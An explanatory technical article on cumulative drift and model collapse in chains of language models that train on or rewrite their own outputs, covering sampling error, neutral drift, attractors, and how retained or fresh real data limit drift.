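# Cumulative drift when language models repeatedly train on or rewrite their own outputs

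## Chains of models and chains of text

Cumulative drift in language models is the gradual change that builds up over many steps when the output of each step becomes the input of the next. A step may be training a new model on the old model's text, or just prompting the same model again, for example to rewrite a paragraph it has already rewritten. Either way the steps form a chain, and each step is a generation. A change too small to notice in one generation may be large after fifty, cancel out, or stop growing after the first few. Which of these happens matters a good deal when the change is in a model's values, meaning here its stable tendencies to prefer, recommend or refuse, as they show in its behaviour or its internal activity.

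Such chains already exist outside the laboratory. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists several routes by which one model's text reaches another model's training. Developers generate synthetic text at scale, refine models on their own outputs, and collect web pages that contain more and more machine-written prose. Collecting web pages can create a chain without anyone intending it.

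### Training, fine-tuning and sampling

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The numbers that define the function are its weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps so that the model gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next in some body of text. Pre-training starts from random weights and uses an enormous corpus. Fine-tuning continues from weights that already work, usually with far less text. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that people who need a language model for some task typically fine-tune a pre-trained one because pre-training is so expensive.

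Sampling turns the probabilities into text. The program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities and draws again, until it draws a token that means "stop". A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. Xie and Hu (2026) note in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that a low temperature removes rare outputs from the text that the next model will learn from. Even at a neutral temperature, chance affects every generation, because a finite batch of text only approximates the probabilities that produced it.

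### What each step hands on

In a training chain, each model learns from text produced by the model before it, and the resulting series of models is called a lineage. Vo and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model with about seven billion weights, on answers that all name the owl. They had this copy continue 30,000 random number sequences, discarded every answer that contained anything but digits and punctuation, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. That model then wrote number sequences to train the next one, and so on to the tenth generation. Only the first model was trained on text about owls, so any preference for owls in the tenth generation has passed from model to model ten times through lists of numbers.

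In a rewriting chain, a model transforms a text, then receives its own output with the same instruction and transforms it again. The text may be unrecognizable by the end, but the model's weights stay the same because no training takes place. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran such chains for 50 steps, with instructions to rephrase a text, take inspiration from it, or continue it.

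Each generation in a training chain can start from the same base model (a restart) or from the previous generation's model (a continuation). Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested both designs with a small model that wrote professional biographies and then learned from them. Their "iterative regeneration" is a restart in which the latest model writes the text used to train the base model again. Their "recursive contamination" is a continuation. Both designs discard the synthetic text of earlier rounds, but in the continuation its influence "persists through the model parameters".

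| Design | What the next generation inherits | Where change can build up |
|---|---|---|
| Training chain, restart | The latest text | The data |
| Training chain, continuation | The latest text and the latest weights | The data and the weights |
| Rewriting chain | The latest text | The text |

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, chose the restart design for this reason. Only the data passes from one generation to the next, so any decline they measure comes from the text, not from weights that drift further each round. But every generation also starts with the base model's original tendencies, so the base model acts as an anchor, a source outside the chain that pulls each step toward a fixed reference. A trait that fades in a restart chain might well hold or grow in a continuation.

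A second choice, independent of the first, is whether new data replace the old or accumulate with them. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, distinguish replacing all earlier data with each generation's synthetic text from accumulating, where the new text joins a pool that still holds the original corpus. They trained a newly initialised model in every generation of their experiments, so no weights carried over. If each round adds as much text as the original corpus held, the original's share of the pool falls to half after one round and a tenth after nine, but it never reaches zero.

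There are recipes in between. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, tried four of them on small models trained from scratch for 50 generations. The incremental cycle replaces a tenth of the dataset with newly generated text each round. By simple multiplication, about 35 percent of the original data remains after ten rounds and half of one percent after fifty. The expanding cycle keeps everything and adds both generated text and some fresh real data. Shumailov and colleagues write the general case as a weighted mixture, with a share α of text from the newest model, a share β from the data behind the previous generation and a share γ from the original source, all summing to one. Full replacement is α = 1, while any γ above zero keeps some data from the original source in the mixture as an anchor.

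### From Bartlett to model collapse

The method is much older than language models. In 1932 the psychologist Frederic Bartlett described experiments in what he called serial reproduction, in which one person reproduced a story or picture from memory, a second person reproduced the first person's version, and so on. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, likens such transmission chains to a laboratory version of the broken-telephone game. Bartlett's material drifted toward what his participants already expected. According to *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, he proposed that people simplify, exaggerate particular details, and change the rest to fit what they know. Psychologists later revived the method to study how stereotypes and values survive retelling, according to *How can you capture cultural dynamics?*

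Iterated learning experiments use a chain of participants, as Bartlett did, but study learning instead of memory. Each participant learns a rule or an artificial language from examples that the previous participant produced, then produces examples for the next. Guo and colleagues describe two results from 2007 that much later work builds on. Griffiths and Kalish proved that a chain of ideal Bayesian learners converges to the learners' prior, which is what they favour before seeing any data. Kalish and colleagues tested people on relationships between two quantities and found that the participants' responses settled into a straight, rising line within one to four generations, whatever relationship the chain started with.

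Machine-learning researchers arrived at the same design because they worried that the web would fill with generated material and later models would train on it. They tested image generators first. In 2023, Briesch and colleagues and several other groups tested language models, and Shumailov and colleagues published their experiments in *Nature* the following year. Most of this work looked for model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on model-made data. Experiments that track a single trait across generations, such as the owl preference or a gender stereotype, are more recent. Vo's and Proskurina's experiments date from late summer 2026.

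### One trait, one equation

These experiments measure such different things that it helps to have one simple description of what a chain can do. Take a single number x, which might be the share of requests that a model refuses, or the positivity score of a text. Suppose that it changes from one generation to the next by the rule

next x = m + a(x − m) + c + noise

Here m is a reference value, such as the value typical of the base model. The factor a is the share of the current deviation from m that carries over to the next generation. The constant c is a shift of the same size and direction in every generation. The noise averages zero, has standard deviation σ at every step, and is independent across generations.

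With a = 1 and c = 0, m drops out of the equation and the next x is the current x plus noise, which makes the process a random walk. The steps have no preferred direction, so they partly cancel. Their variances add, so after n generations the variance is nσ² and the typical distance from the start is σ√n. After a hundred generations, the trait is typically about 10σ from where it started, in an unpredictable direction.

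If a = 1 but c is not zero, the chain has a trend, and its average displacement from the start after n generations is n times c. Random variation can still hide a weak trend for many generations. The average displacement matches the typical random displacement only after (σ/c)² generations, or 25 when c is a fifth of σ.

When a lies between 0 and 1, the chain settles around an attractor. Without noise, x would settle at m + c/(1 − a). If a = 0.9 and c = 0, a deviation from m shrinks to 90 percent of its original size after one generation, 81 percent after two, and half after ln 0.5 / ln 0.9, or about 6.6 generations. Each generation adds new noise while the effect of earlier noise fades, so the variance levels off at a value V that satisfies V = a²V + σ². This gives V = σ²/(1 − a²), about 5.3 times the variance of one step. The typical distance from the resting value is then about 2.3 step-sizes,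 however long the chain runs. A random walk with the same step-size is typically further than that from its starting point by the sixth generation.

The attractor case also shows why a steady bias need not cause unlimited change. With a = 0.9, a constant push c moves the resting value by 10c. Once the trait reaches the new resting value, it stops moving on average, even though the push continues at every step.

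Real chains may not follow such a simple rule. In the owl lineages of Vo and colleagues, the share of answers that mention an owl fell from 100 percent to 55.6 percent in the first generation, a loss of 44 percent. By the tenth generation it was 21.1 percent, an average loss of only about 10 percent per generation after the first. If the share were simply fading toward the untreated base model's rate of zero, it would fall by the same proportion every generation. If a were above 1, deviations would grow on their own, faster and faster, until the trait hit some limit.

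### Fixed points, basins and cycles

A resting value is an example of a fixed point, a state that the step leaves unchanged. For a rewriting chain, a fixed point would be a paragraph that the model returns word for word when asked to rephrase it. The basin of an attractor is the set of starting states from which the chain ends up at that attractor, much as a river basin is all the land that drains to one outlet. One process can have several attractors, each with its own basin.

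An attractor can also consist of more than one state. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase sentences fifteen times in succession and found that the versions began to alternate. In one example, the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the United States Senate, "serves as a safeguard" in round seven, "acts as a protection" in round eight, and "serves as a safeguard" again in round nine. The chain has settled into a two-step cycle, in which each text differs from the one before it but nearly or exactly matches the one two rounds earlier.

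### Telling the cases apart in data

The most direct test is to start chains in different places. Under a random walk or a trend, the average gap between two chains stays as wide as it was at the outset. Under an attractor with a = 0.9 it halves every 6.6 generations. Perez and colleagues built their study around this comparison, with 20 starting texts and five runs from each, for every combination of model and instruction. They then fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the final text from the same property of the initial text:

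final value = I + s × initial value

A slope s of 1 would mean that the initial differences remain in full, and a slope of 0 would mean that the final value does not depend on the initial one. They place the attractor at I/(1 − s) and define its strength as 1 − s. This is the one-trait equation applied over fifty steps, so s corresponds to a⁵⁰. A pull of one percent per step (a = 0.99) reduces the slope to about 0.61.

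Their definition is broad, however, because any slope between 0 and 1 counts as a theoretical attractor. A slope of 0.95 would imply a half-life of nearly 700 steps, and a pull that weak would be practically undetectable in a chain of 50 steps. An attractor's strength therefore matters much more than whether it exists.

Guo and colleagues applied the same test to training chains. They started some chains from ordinary text and others from an artificial corpus with perfectly regular grammar, to see whether the starting point mattered. If chains with different starting points do not converge, that does not prove they are drifting without settling, since they may be in different basins of attraction.

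Repeated runs from the same start help distinguish a random walk, a trend and an attractor. In a random walk, the runs spread apart without limit. Under a trend, they spread just as fast, but their average also moves. Near an attractor, the spread levels off, but the difference is slow to appear. After ten generations, the variance between runs is 10σ² for a random walk and about 4.6σ² for an attractor with a = 0.9, and distinguishing the two reliably takes many more than a handful of runs. Guo and colleagues ran five per condition over ten generations, and Vo and colleagues ran three lineages to the same depth. The researchers chose the first models of two of those three lineages because an unusually large share of their number sequences passed the filter, so the spread among the three doesn't measure chance variation.

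Another useful check is whether the steps shrink. Averaged over many runs, the steps of a random walk are close to zero from the start, those of a trend keep their size, and those toward an attractor get smaller as the distance closes. This shrinking can be slow. A trait that starts ten units from its resting value with a = 0.9 moves by 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66 units in its first five generations, and with a little noise this is easily mistaken for a trend. The check fails for a two-step cycle because the steps stay large, so Wang and colleagues compare each text with the one two rounds earlier.

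Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, used regression to look for shrinking steps in conversations. At each turn, they measured how far a model's token probabilities were from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. They then fitted the change in this distance from one turn to the next against the current distance. A negative slope means that large distances tend to shrink, and the estimated equilibrium is the distance at which the fitted change is zero. In the notation above, the slope is a − 1, or −0.1 when a is 0.9.

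Their runs lasted only eight to ten turns, and in series that short the regression is biased toward showing a pull. Even a pure random walk has a highest point in its record, and every move from that point is downward. Measurement error adds to this bias, since a reading that is too high by chance is usually followed by a lower one. A negative slope from a short run is therefore weak evidence of an attractor unless chains from different starts also converge.

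## Sampling error and the loss of rare behaviour

Even if each language model in a training chain could learn the frequencies in its training text perfectly, the models would still change along the chain, because each one learns from only a finite sample of its predecessor's output. If a model refuses 10 percent of requests, a batch of 1,000 answers should contain about 100 refusals, but it could easily contain 91 or 112. The next model learns the rate in that batch, and its own output varies around the new rate rather than the original 10 percent.

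### The first demonstration

Shumailov and colleagues made this problem widely known with an experiment on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on held-out text from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones.

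They then cut the corpus into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and fine-tuned the next generation on the output, which was as large as the original corpus. They ran each of two recipes five times. In the first, each generation made five passes through its data and saw no original text after the start. These models lost "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which presumably means that their perplexity rose from 34 to between 54 and 62. In the second, each generation made ten passes and a random tenth of the original data stayed in the mix, and performance fell only slightly.

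In the sample outputs, the first model continued a passage about medieval church towers with more or less plausible sentences about architecture. The fifth-generation model produced a long list of languages, and the ninth wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Repetition of this kind is a common fault of small models, so the researchers also tried penalising repeated phrases, which roughly doubled perplexity.

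Shumailov et al. distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses information about the tails of the distribution (its improbable outputs), from late collapse, in which the distribution bears little resemblance to the original and usually has much less variance. In their experiments, the output of later generations became less varied, as more and more of it was text to which the first model gave high probability. Later generations also accumulated errors, writing some text that the first model would practically never have produced.

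Shumailov and colleagues name two sources of error besides sampling, the limited range of distributions that a network can represent and the imperfections of the training procedure. Their mathematical argument isolates sampling error, but their experiment does not. It used beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and returns a highly probable text instead of sampling at random. Beam search discards rare continuations in every generation, however large the corpus. The experiment is therefore good evidence that collapse happens, but only weak evidence of how fast sampling error alone would cause it.

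### Always or never

The effect of chance alone is easiest to calculate for a behaviour with two outcomes. Let p be the probability that a model refuses a certain kind of request, let each generation learn from n answers by the previous one, and let it copy the observed rate exactly. All the data come from the latest model, which is α = 1 in the mixture of Shumailov and colleagues. (Their article originally misprinted this condition, and Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025), in *Author Correction*, changed only that.)

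The number of refusals in a batch follows a binomial distribution with mean np and variance np(1 − p). Dividing by n gives the next generation's rate, which has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n. The expected change is therefore zero, as in a random walk, but the typical size of the change depends on p. It is largest when p is one half and zero when p is 0 or 1. If a batch contains no refusals, the next model and all later ones will never refuse. They will always refuse if the batch contains only refusals.

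Every chain eventually reaches one of these two ends. If thousands of chains all start at 10 percent, their average stays at about 10 percent in every generation, because the expected rate never changes. Once every chain has reached either 0 or 100 percent, that average means about a tenth of them ended at "always" and the rest at "never". *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that, for any number of possible next tokens, the chance that a given token is the only one left equals its initial probability.

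Variety follows a more regular course. The product p(1 − p) is half the probability that two randomly chosen answers differ. Its expected value one generation later is

p − [p² + p(1 − p)/n] = p(1 − p)(1 − 1/n)

because the expected square of the new rate is p² plus the variance of the step. Expected variety thus falls by a fraction 1/n per generation, whatever p is. Its half-life is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − 1/n), or about 0.69n generations. That comes to 69 generations for n = 100, about 690 for n = 1,000 and about 690,000 for a million.

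So a process with no preferred direction still ends in a fixed state. Chance determines which one, but the loss of variety is certain. This complicates the test of starting chains in different places, because the averages for chains that start at 10 percent and at 60 percent stay 50 percentage points apart forever. That pattern looks like a random walk that never settles, even though every chain eventually does.

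How fast the loss is depends on what counts as n. Seddik and colleagues call total collapse relatively fast. They prove that the expected time until only one token survives lies between a multiple of n and a multiple of n², and their simulations suggest that it is close to proportional to n. But their n is the number of examples of one particular context, which can be small even in a huge corpus. If a corpus holds 100,000 answers and only one in a thousand responds to a certain kind of request, the model has 100 examples of how to behave in that situation, and the behaviour's half-life is 69 generations rather than the 69,000 implied by the size of the whole corpus. Real networks share weights across contexts, so answers to similar requests also provide some information. The effective n for a model's behaviour in an unusual situation is therefore probably between 100 and 100,000 in this example,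 and it could vary a lot between situations.

### Why rare behaviour goes first

Riis (2026) notes in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, an exact treatment of such chains, that a word with frequency p is missing from a batch of M independently sampled tokens with probability (1 − p)^M. The same formula applies to behaviours if M is the number of answers. With 1,000 answers per generation, a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand answers has a 37 percent chance of vanishing in the first generation, compared with about 0.004 percent for one that occurs once in a hundred.

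Nothing selects against the rarer behaviour. Its expected frequency stays the same, but only because it becomes more common in a few chains by luck while it disappears from most others.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long rare items last. For an item that occurs λ times in a large original corpus, the chance of surviving k generations is close to 1 − exp(−λg), where g starts at 1 for the first generation and each later value is 1 − exp(−previous g). After many generations g is roughly 2/k. The formula gives these chances of survival:

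| Occurrences in the original corpus | After 1 generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 86% |

The time until an item disappears grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred at the start. Suresh and colleagues tested their bounds on simple word-sequence models of wikitext2 that generated a million tokens per generation, and the bounds held. They conclude that a model that copies frequencies almost perfectly would take a very long time to lose reasonably common words. Seddik and colleagues use the same mathematics but sound more alarmed because they consider the next token in one specific context, whereas Suresh and colleagues consider a common word in a large corpus.

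How likely a phrase is to survive depends on how often the whole phrase occurs. A distinctive three-word sequence is much rarer than any of its words, so it tends to disappear while all three words survive. Once it is gone, Riis's models fall back on shorter contexts and produce more generic phrasing. Similarly, a model might keep a general habit of refusing after losing an unusual exception to it, and its overall refusal rate would barely change.

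### Traits that vary by degree

Some traits, such as the length of an answer or how positive it is, vary by degree. Suppose such a trait follows a normal distribution with variance v. Each generation draws n values from the previous model's distribution, then sets its own mean and variance to the sample's mean and average squared distance from that mean. This is maximum-likelihood fitting, which picks the normal distribution under which the sample is most probable.

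The fitted variance is slightly too small on average because it is calculated from the sample's own mean, which is closer to the sampled points than the true mean is. For sample size n and original variance v, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)v after one generation and (1 − 1/n)^k times v after k generations. With n = 100, the expected variance after 100 generations is about 37 percent of the original.

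The mean wanders in the meantime. Each step has a variance equal to the current variance divided by n, and the sum of these expected step variances over k generations is

v[1 − (1 − 1/n)^k]

or about 0.63v in the same example. A typical chain's mean therefore ends up roughly 0.8 original standard deviations from where it began. The 0.37v that remains within the models and the 0.63v between the means of different chains add up to v exactly. In other words, variety within a model has turned into differences between lineages. A developer who follows only one lineage would see its answers narrow around a value that nobody chose.

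Shumailov and colleagues prove that the fitted variance shrinks to zero with probability 1 even when the squared distances are divided by n − 1 instead of n, which makes each estimate right on average. This happens because changes in variance multiply. With n = 100, a typical step changes the variance by about 14 percent in either direction, and a rise of 14 percent followed by a fall of 14 percent leaves 98 percent of the original variance. The logarithm of the variance therefore falls by about 1/n per generation on average, with random steps of about √(2/n). By the (σ/c)² rule for a trend hidden in noise, the trend matches the random movement only after about 2n generations, or 200 in this case.

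The average variance across many chains can stay high even when most of them collapse. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, simulated 10,000 chains with 100 samples per generation and an unbiased estimate of the variance, starting from a variance of 1. The variance had fallen below 0.05 in about a tenth of the chains after 100 generations, and in more than 70 percent after 500. By then, however, the largest variance in any chain exceeded 10,000, and a handful of such chains keeps the average up while nearly all the others collapse. Xu and colleagues argue that collapse should therefore be defined by what almost every chain does, since a developer of language models sees one outcome and not an average of thousands. With maximum-likelihood fitting, the average also overstates what a typical chain keeps. After 100 generations with 100 samples each, the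 average variance is 37 percent of the original, but the median chain keeps only about 13 percent.

Collapse again takes longer with larger samples. Suresh and colleagues show that the probability that the standard deviation is still above a chosen threshold falls at least as fast as exp(−k/(4n − 1)), up to a constant factor, so ten times as many samples delay the collapse roughly tenfold. They also show that the mean eventually stops drifting, because its steps shrink along with the standard deviation, though it settles at a different value in each chain.

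### Neutral drift as a yardstick

Population geneticists have used the two-outcome model for decades and call it the Wright–Fisher model. In their version, the samples are the members of a generation and the two behaviours are variants of a gene. They call the resulting change genetic drift or neutral drift, a narrower use of "drift" that covers only change by chance. Riis proves that a chain of models that learn only word frequencies is exactly such a process when each new corpus completely replaces the last.

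*Neutral Evolution* (Blythe, 2011) proposed neutral drift as a null model for changes in human language. The model assumes that speakers copy what they hear without favouring any variant, and researchers look for other causes only where the record departs from its predictions. Many different assumptions about memory and conversation lead to the same equation, under which every variant but one eventually dies out. Copying errors can keep several variants in use indefinitely by reintroducing others, as mutations do in biology.

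*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) provides the strongest test of neutral drift as a yardstick for language models. Le began with trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, and trained them on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*. Each generation learned from 30,000 tokens written by the previous one, and Le counted how many rare words, defined as those outside the thousand most common, remained. After twelve generations, the Darwin lineages kept 20 percent of the rare words in their first corpus and the Melville lineages kept 18 percent. A neutral drift calculation, based only on word counts and not fitted to the results, predicted the same two figures. Its largest error across all conditions and generations, including lineages that received some fresh human text, was under three percentage points.

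Neural networks fit the neutral drift prediction less well. Le repeated the experiment with OPT-125m as a restart chain, sampling text at temperature 1 from an empty start so that no human text could enter through the prompts. This removed the beam search and human prompts of Shumailov's design, but the models still deteriorated, with perplexity on human text rising from 47 to 102 over ten generations. Rare words, however, disappeared more slowly than predicted over the ten generations. The first copy kept 75 percent of them, close to the predicted 78 percent, but the tenth generation still had 59 percent, compared with a predicted 33 percent.

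According to Le, the pre-trained weights probably resupply words that have dropped out of the corpus, so a word missing from one batch can return in the next. If so, zero is no longer an absorbing state, as it is in the two-outcome model, where loss is permanent. A continuation has no such fixed source of lost words.

According to *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026), trained networks behave like Wright–Fisher drift plus a bias of measurable size and direction. Its sequence-generating networks gave some probability to items they had never seen, which made them collapse more slowly than drift predicts but also kept spurious variants in circulation. Such errors can be very harmful. Le's smallest network, a transformer that wrote Darwin's text letter by letter, misspelled most rare words in its first generation and had only 4 percent of them left after six generations. Slower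 loss of variety does not prove that a network copies faithfully, because some of the remaining variety may be new mistakes.

### Larger samples and biased steps

Larger samples should reduce any drift that comes from finite sampling. Xu and colleagues asked how quickly the samples would have to grow to keep a chain of models close to its starting point indefinitely. They treat training on model-generated data as a random walk of the model's parameters, in which the sample size sets the length of each step and the estimation method determines whether the steps tend in a particular direction.

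Their simplest case is a bell curve with a known variance of 1 and an unknown mean. Each generation's estimate adds an error with variance 1 divided by its sample size. If every generation uses n samples, the total error variance after T generations is T/n, which grows without limit. If the sample starts at n and doubles every generation, the total never exceeds 2/n. Slower growth also keeps the total bounded, as long as the sample at generation t grows in proportion to t raised to a power above 1. At a power of 1.1, generation 100 needs about 158 times the initial sample.

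Biased estimates require faster sample growth than unbiased ones. Xu and colleagues add a bias of 1/√n to each estimate, where n is the sample size, so a larger sample reduces the bias but never removes it. The biases all have the same direction, so they add up instead of canceling. To keep the total bounded, the sample must grow faster than t², where t is the generation number, which means more than 10,000 times the initial sample at generation 100. If the bias does not shrink as the sample grows, no amount of additional data can prevent collapse.

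They also compare an unbiased estimator, which averages 100 samples, with a biased one, which averages 200 samples and then adds a constant 1/√200. Both have an expected squared error of 1/100 for each parameter in a single step, so a test of one generation's accuracy could not distinguish them. Over 100 generations, the unbiased estimator's errors add up to an expected squared error of 1. The biased estimator's random errors contribute only 0.5, but its constant shifts add up to 100/√200, or about 7.1, which contributes another 50 when squared. Its total expected squared error is therefore about fifty times as large.

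A later model can also be more accurate than the first by chance. In the Gaussian case, Xu and colleagues prove that the probability of this never exceeds one half, whatever the sample sizes. For a single parameter and equal sample sizes, their formula gives about 35 percent for the second model, and the probability falls with further generations.

Sampling temperature can introduce a bias that more data does not reduce. A temperature of 0.7 raises the odds of each choice to the power 1/0.7. If a refusal depends on a single token with a probability of 10 percent, the refusal rate falls to 4.2 percent in the first generation, 1.1 percent in the second and 0.2 percent in the third, even with unlimited samples. By chance alone, with 1,000 answers per generation, the expected variety would take about 690 generations to halve. The temperature also makes the direction of change predictable, because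 whichever option starts below one half moves towards zero.

*Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (2026) found a large effect in a small recurrent network followed over successive generations. The network's error on held-out text hardly rose at a temperature of 1, but rose about ninety times as fast per generation at 0.7. In the same work, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, reached a perplexity of roughly 1,960 after 15 generations at a temperature of 0.8. That figure alone doesn't show how much temperature, sampling error and imperfect training each contributed, but a larger synthetic corpus would have reduced only the sampling error.

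## How retained and fresh data hold a chain in place

Rare words disappear and averages drift in these chains because each model learns only from the previous model's text. If the developer keeps the original text in the training data, every later model also learns from it, and each generation's errors have less effect. Gerstgrasser and colleagues changed the debate about model collapse in 2024 by quantifying this reduction in a simple mathematical model and in experiments with small language models.

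### Replacement against accumulation

Their mathematical model is linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of d input features. The first generation estimates the weights from T real examples whose labels contain random noise of variance σ². It then labels the same inputs, with new noise of the same variance, and the second generation learns from those labels. For independent features of equal variance, the first model's expected squared error, leaving aside the noise that nobody could predict, is

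E = σ²d/(T − d − 1)

Under replacement, every generation adds another E, so generation n has an error of nE, as in a random walk. Under accumulation, generation n learns from the original batch and n − 1 synthetic ones, and the newest batch is only 1/n of the pool. Its noise therefore moves the estimate by 1/n as much as it would alone, which contributes E/n² to the squared error. The total is

E(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

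and it never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times E.

Accumulation also gives later models more data, which alone might explain the result. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested this by replacing the old data with a purely synthetic set as large as the accumulated pool. The error then grows roughly with the logarithm of n, much more slowly than under ordinary replacement but still without limit. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

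| Generation | Replace | Replace with ever larger sets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

In an accumulating chain, each estimate equals the previous one plus a random step. The steps shrink until the chain practically stops, at a slightly different place in every lineage. Nothing pulls the chain back towards its start, so it has no attractor in the usual sense. The chance errors in the original data also stay forever, because every synthetic batch copies them.

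Language models followed the same pattern when Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained them on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with about 470 million tokens. Under replacement, the loss of a GPT-2 model with nine million weights rose from 1.82 to 2.39 by the fourth generation and 2.91 by the tenth. Loss here is the logarithm of perplexity, so perplexity tripled from about 6 to 18. Under accumulation, the loss was 1.74 in the fourth generation, slightly better than at the start. Training on the larger, purely synthetic set gave a loss of 2.18. At a sampling temperature of 0.3, the loss under replacement reached 9.85 by the tenth generation, while under accumulation it was 1.75 in the fourth.

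The small improvement under accumulation probably comes from longer training, because a larger pool means more training steps and the synthetic stories contain no new information about the real ones. The researchers tabulate losses for accumulation only through the fourth generation, when the original stories still make up a quarter of the pool, so the claim that the error stays limited over many generations rests mainly on the regression proof.

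Their image experiment was less reassuring. They trained variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, on photographs of faces, and the error kept rising under accumulation, though far more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but glasses and accessories largely disappeared. The last model could still reproduce glasses accurately when given a photograph of someone wearing them. An uncommon behaviour in a language model might similarly become rare in its outputs even though the model can still produce it.

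### What an anchor does to a steady push

Regression noise has no preferred direction. Suppose instead that something pushes a trait the same way in every generation, and that each generation mixes in a fixed share k of the original signal. Measure the trait x from its original value, and let b be the push that remains after mixing:

next x = (1 − k)x + b + noise

This is the one-trait equation with a = 1 − k. The accumulated effect of the random steps therefore stays bounded around the start, but the push b leaves a lasting offset of b/k. If b = 0.01 and k = 0.1, the offset is 0.1. Without the anchor, the push would move the trait by 0.1 every ten generations indefinitely.

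Weakening the anchor increases drift from a push more than drift from noise. If k falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the typical random distance grows from about 2.3 to 7.1 step-sizes, while the offset from the push grows tenfold, from 0.1 to 1. The anchor's effect is also easy to miss in short experiments. After ten generations with k = 0.1, the trait has moved by 0.065, compared with 0.1 without an anchor.

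Accumulation handles a push differently. If each new batch is shifted by b relative to the model that wrote it, generation n has moved by

b(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

This sum has no upper limit, so accumulation does not strictly bound the drift from a directed push, as it does the drift from noise. But the sum grows so slowly that a push of 0.01 would need about 34,000 generations to move the trait by 0.1. For any realistic number of generations, keeping all the data works better than a fixed ten percent anchor.

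That comparison assumes that every round adds the same amount of text. If each round instead adds as much synthetic text as the pool already holds, the newest model always supplies half the data, and the trait drifts steadily, by b/2 per generation. Earlier image experiments by Martínez and colleagues provide a hint of this. According to Gerstgrasser and colleagues, accumulation seemed to fail in those experiments only when each round added twice as much synthetic data as had built up so far.

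Model-generated data can also serve as an anchor. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another and finds, across a wide range of settings, that models avoid collapse if all their data come from stable sources. In one example, a model trains only on another model's output and still doesn't collapse, because that other model draws only on stable data. TinyStories is a practical example, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories that serve as "real" data. An anchor preserves the characteristics of its source, including any slant.

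### How much real data, and with what weight

A developer might train each new model on the original data plus synthetic text from only the latest model. Seddik and colleagues studied this design with the same frequency-copying models that collapse under replacement. They proved that the expected distance from the first model stays within a limit that does not depend on the number of generations. For this limit to guarantee a small distance, there must be exponentially less synthetic data than real data.

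The requirement is much milder for a single behaviour with two outcomes, such as refusing or answering. If every generation trains on the same N original answers, with refusal rate p, plus any number of synthetic answers, and each model reproduces the rate in the mixture exactly, the variance around the first model's rate never exceeds p(1 − p)/(2N). With 1,000 original answers and a refusal rate of 10 percent, the rate typically stays within 0.7 percentage points of the first model's, however long the chain runs and however much synthetic text it includes. The bound of Seddik and colleagues covers the probabilities of all possible next tokens at once, and is a sufficient condition rather than a necessary one. As before, N counts only examples of the situation in question, so the original data limit drift less in rare situations.

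Keeping data from recent generations does not replace keeping the original data. Seddik and colleagues also simulated chains that drew on only the last few models, which delayed collapse but did not prevent it. When each generation instead sampled from a pool of the real data and all earlier generations' data, only one of 100 chains ended up with a single token within 500 generations, even though each model learned from just ten samples.

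Sometimes the original data are unavailable, for example because a privacy law limits how long a company may keep them. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, analyse chains that receive a fresh batch of real data in every round and combine it with text from the previous model. In their simplest case, each generation estimates the mean of a bell curve as

w × (mean of the fresh data) + (1 − w) × (mean of the synthetic data)

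The weight w plays the part of k. Synthetic data are useful here because the previous model carries information about earlier real batches that the developer no longer has. If r is the ratio of real to synthetic samples, the long-run error is smallest at

w = (√(r² + 4r) − r)/2

With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, the best weight on the real data is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, and the expected squared error is also 0.618 times that of the fresh batch alone. Pooling the two batches gives w = 0.5 and an error of 0.667 times the fresh batch's, which is only slightly worse. The difference grows when synthetic data dominate. With a hundred synthetic samples for every real one, the best weight on real data is about 0.095, nearly ten times their share of the pool, and it reduces the error to 0.095 times that of the fresh batch, compared with about 0.5 times for pooling.

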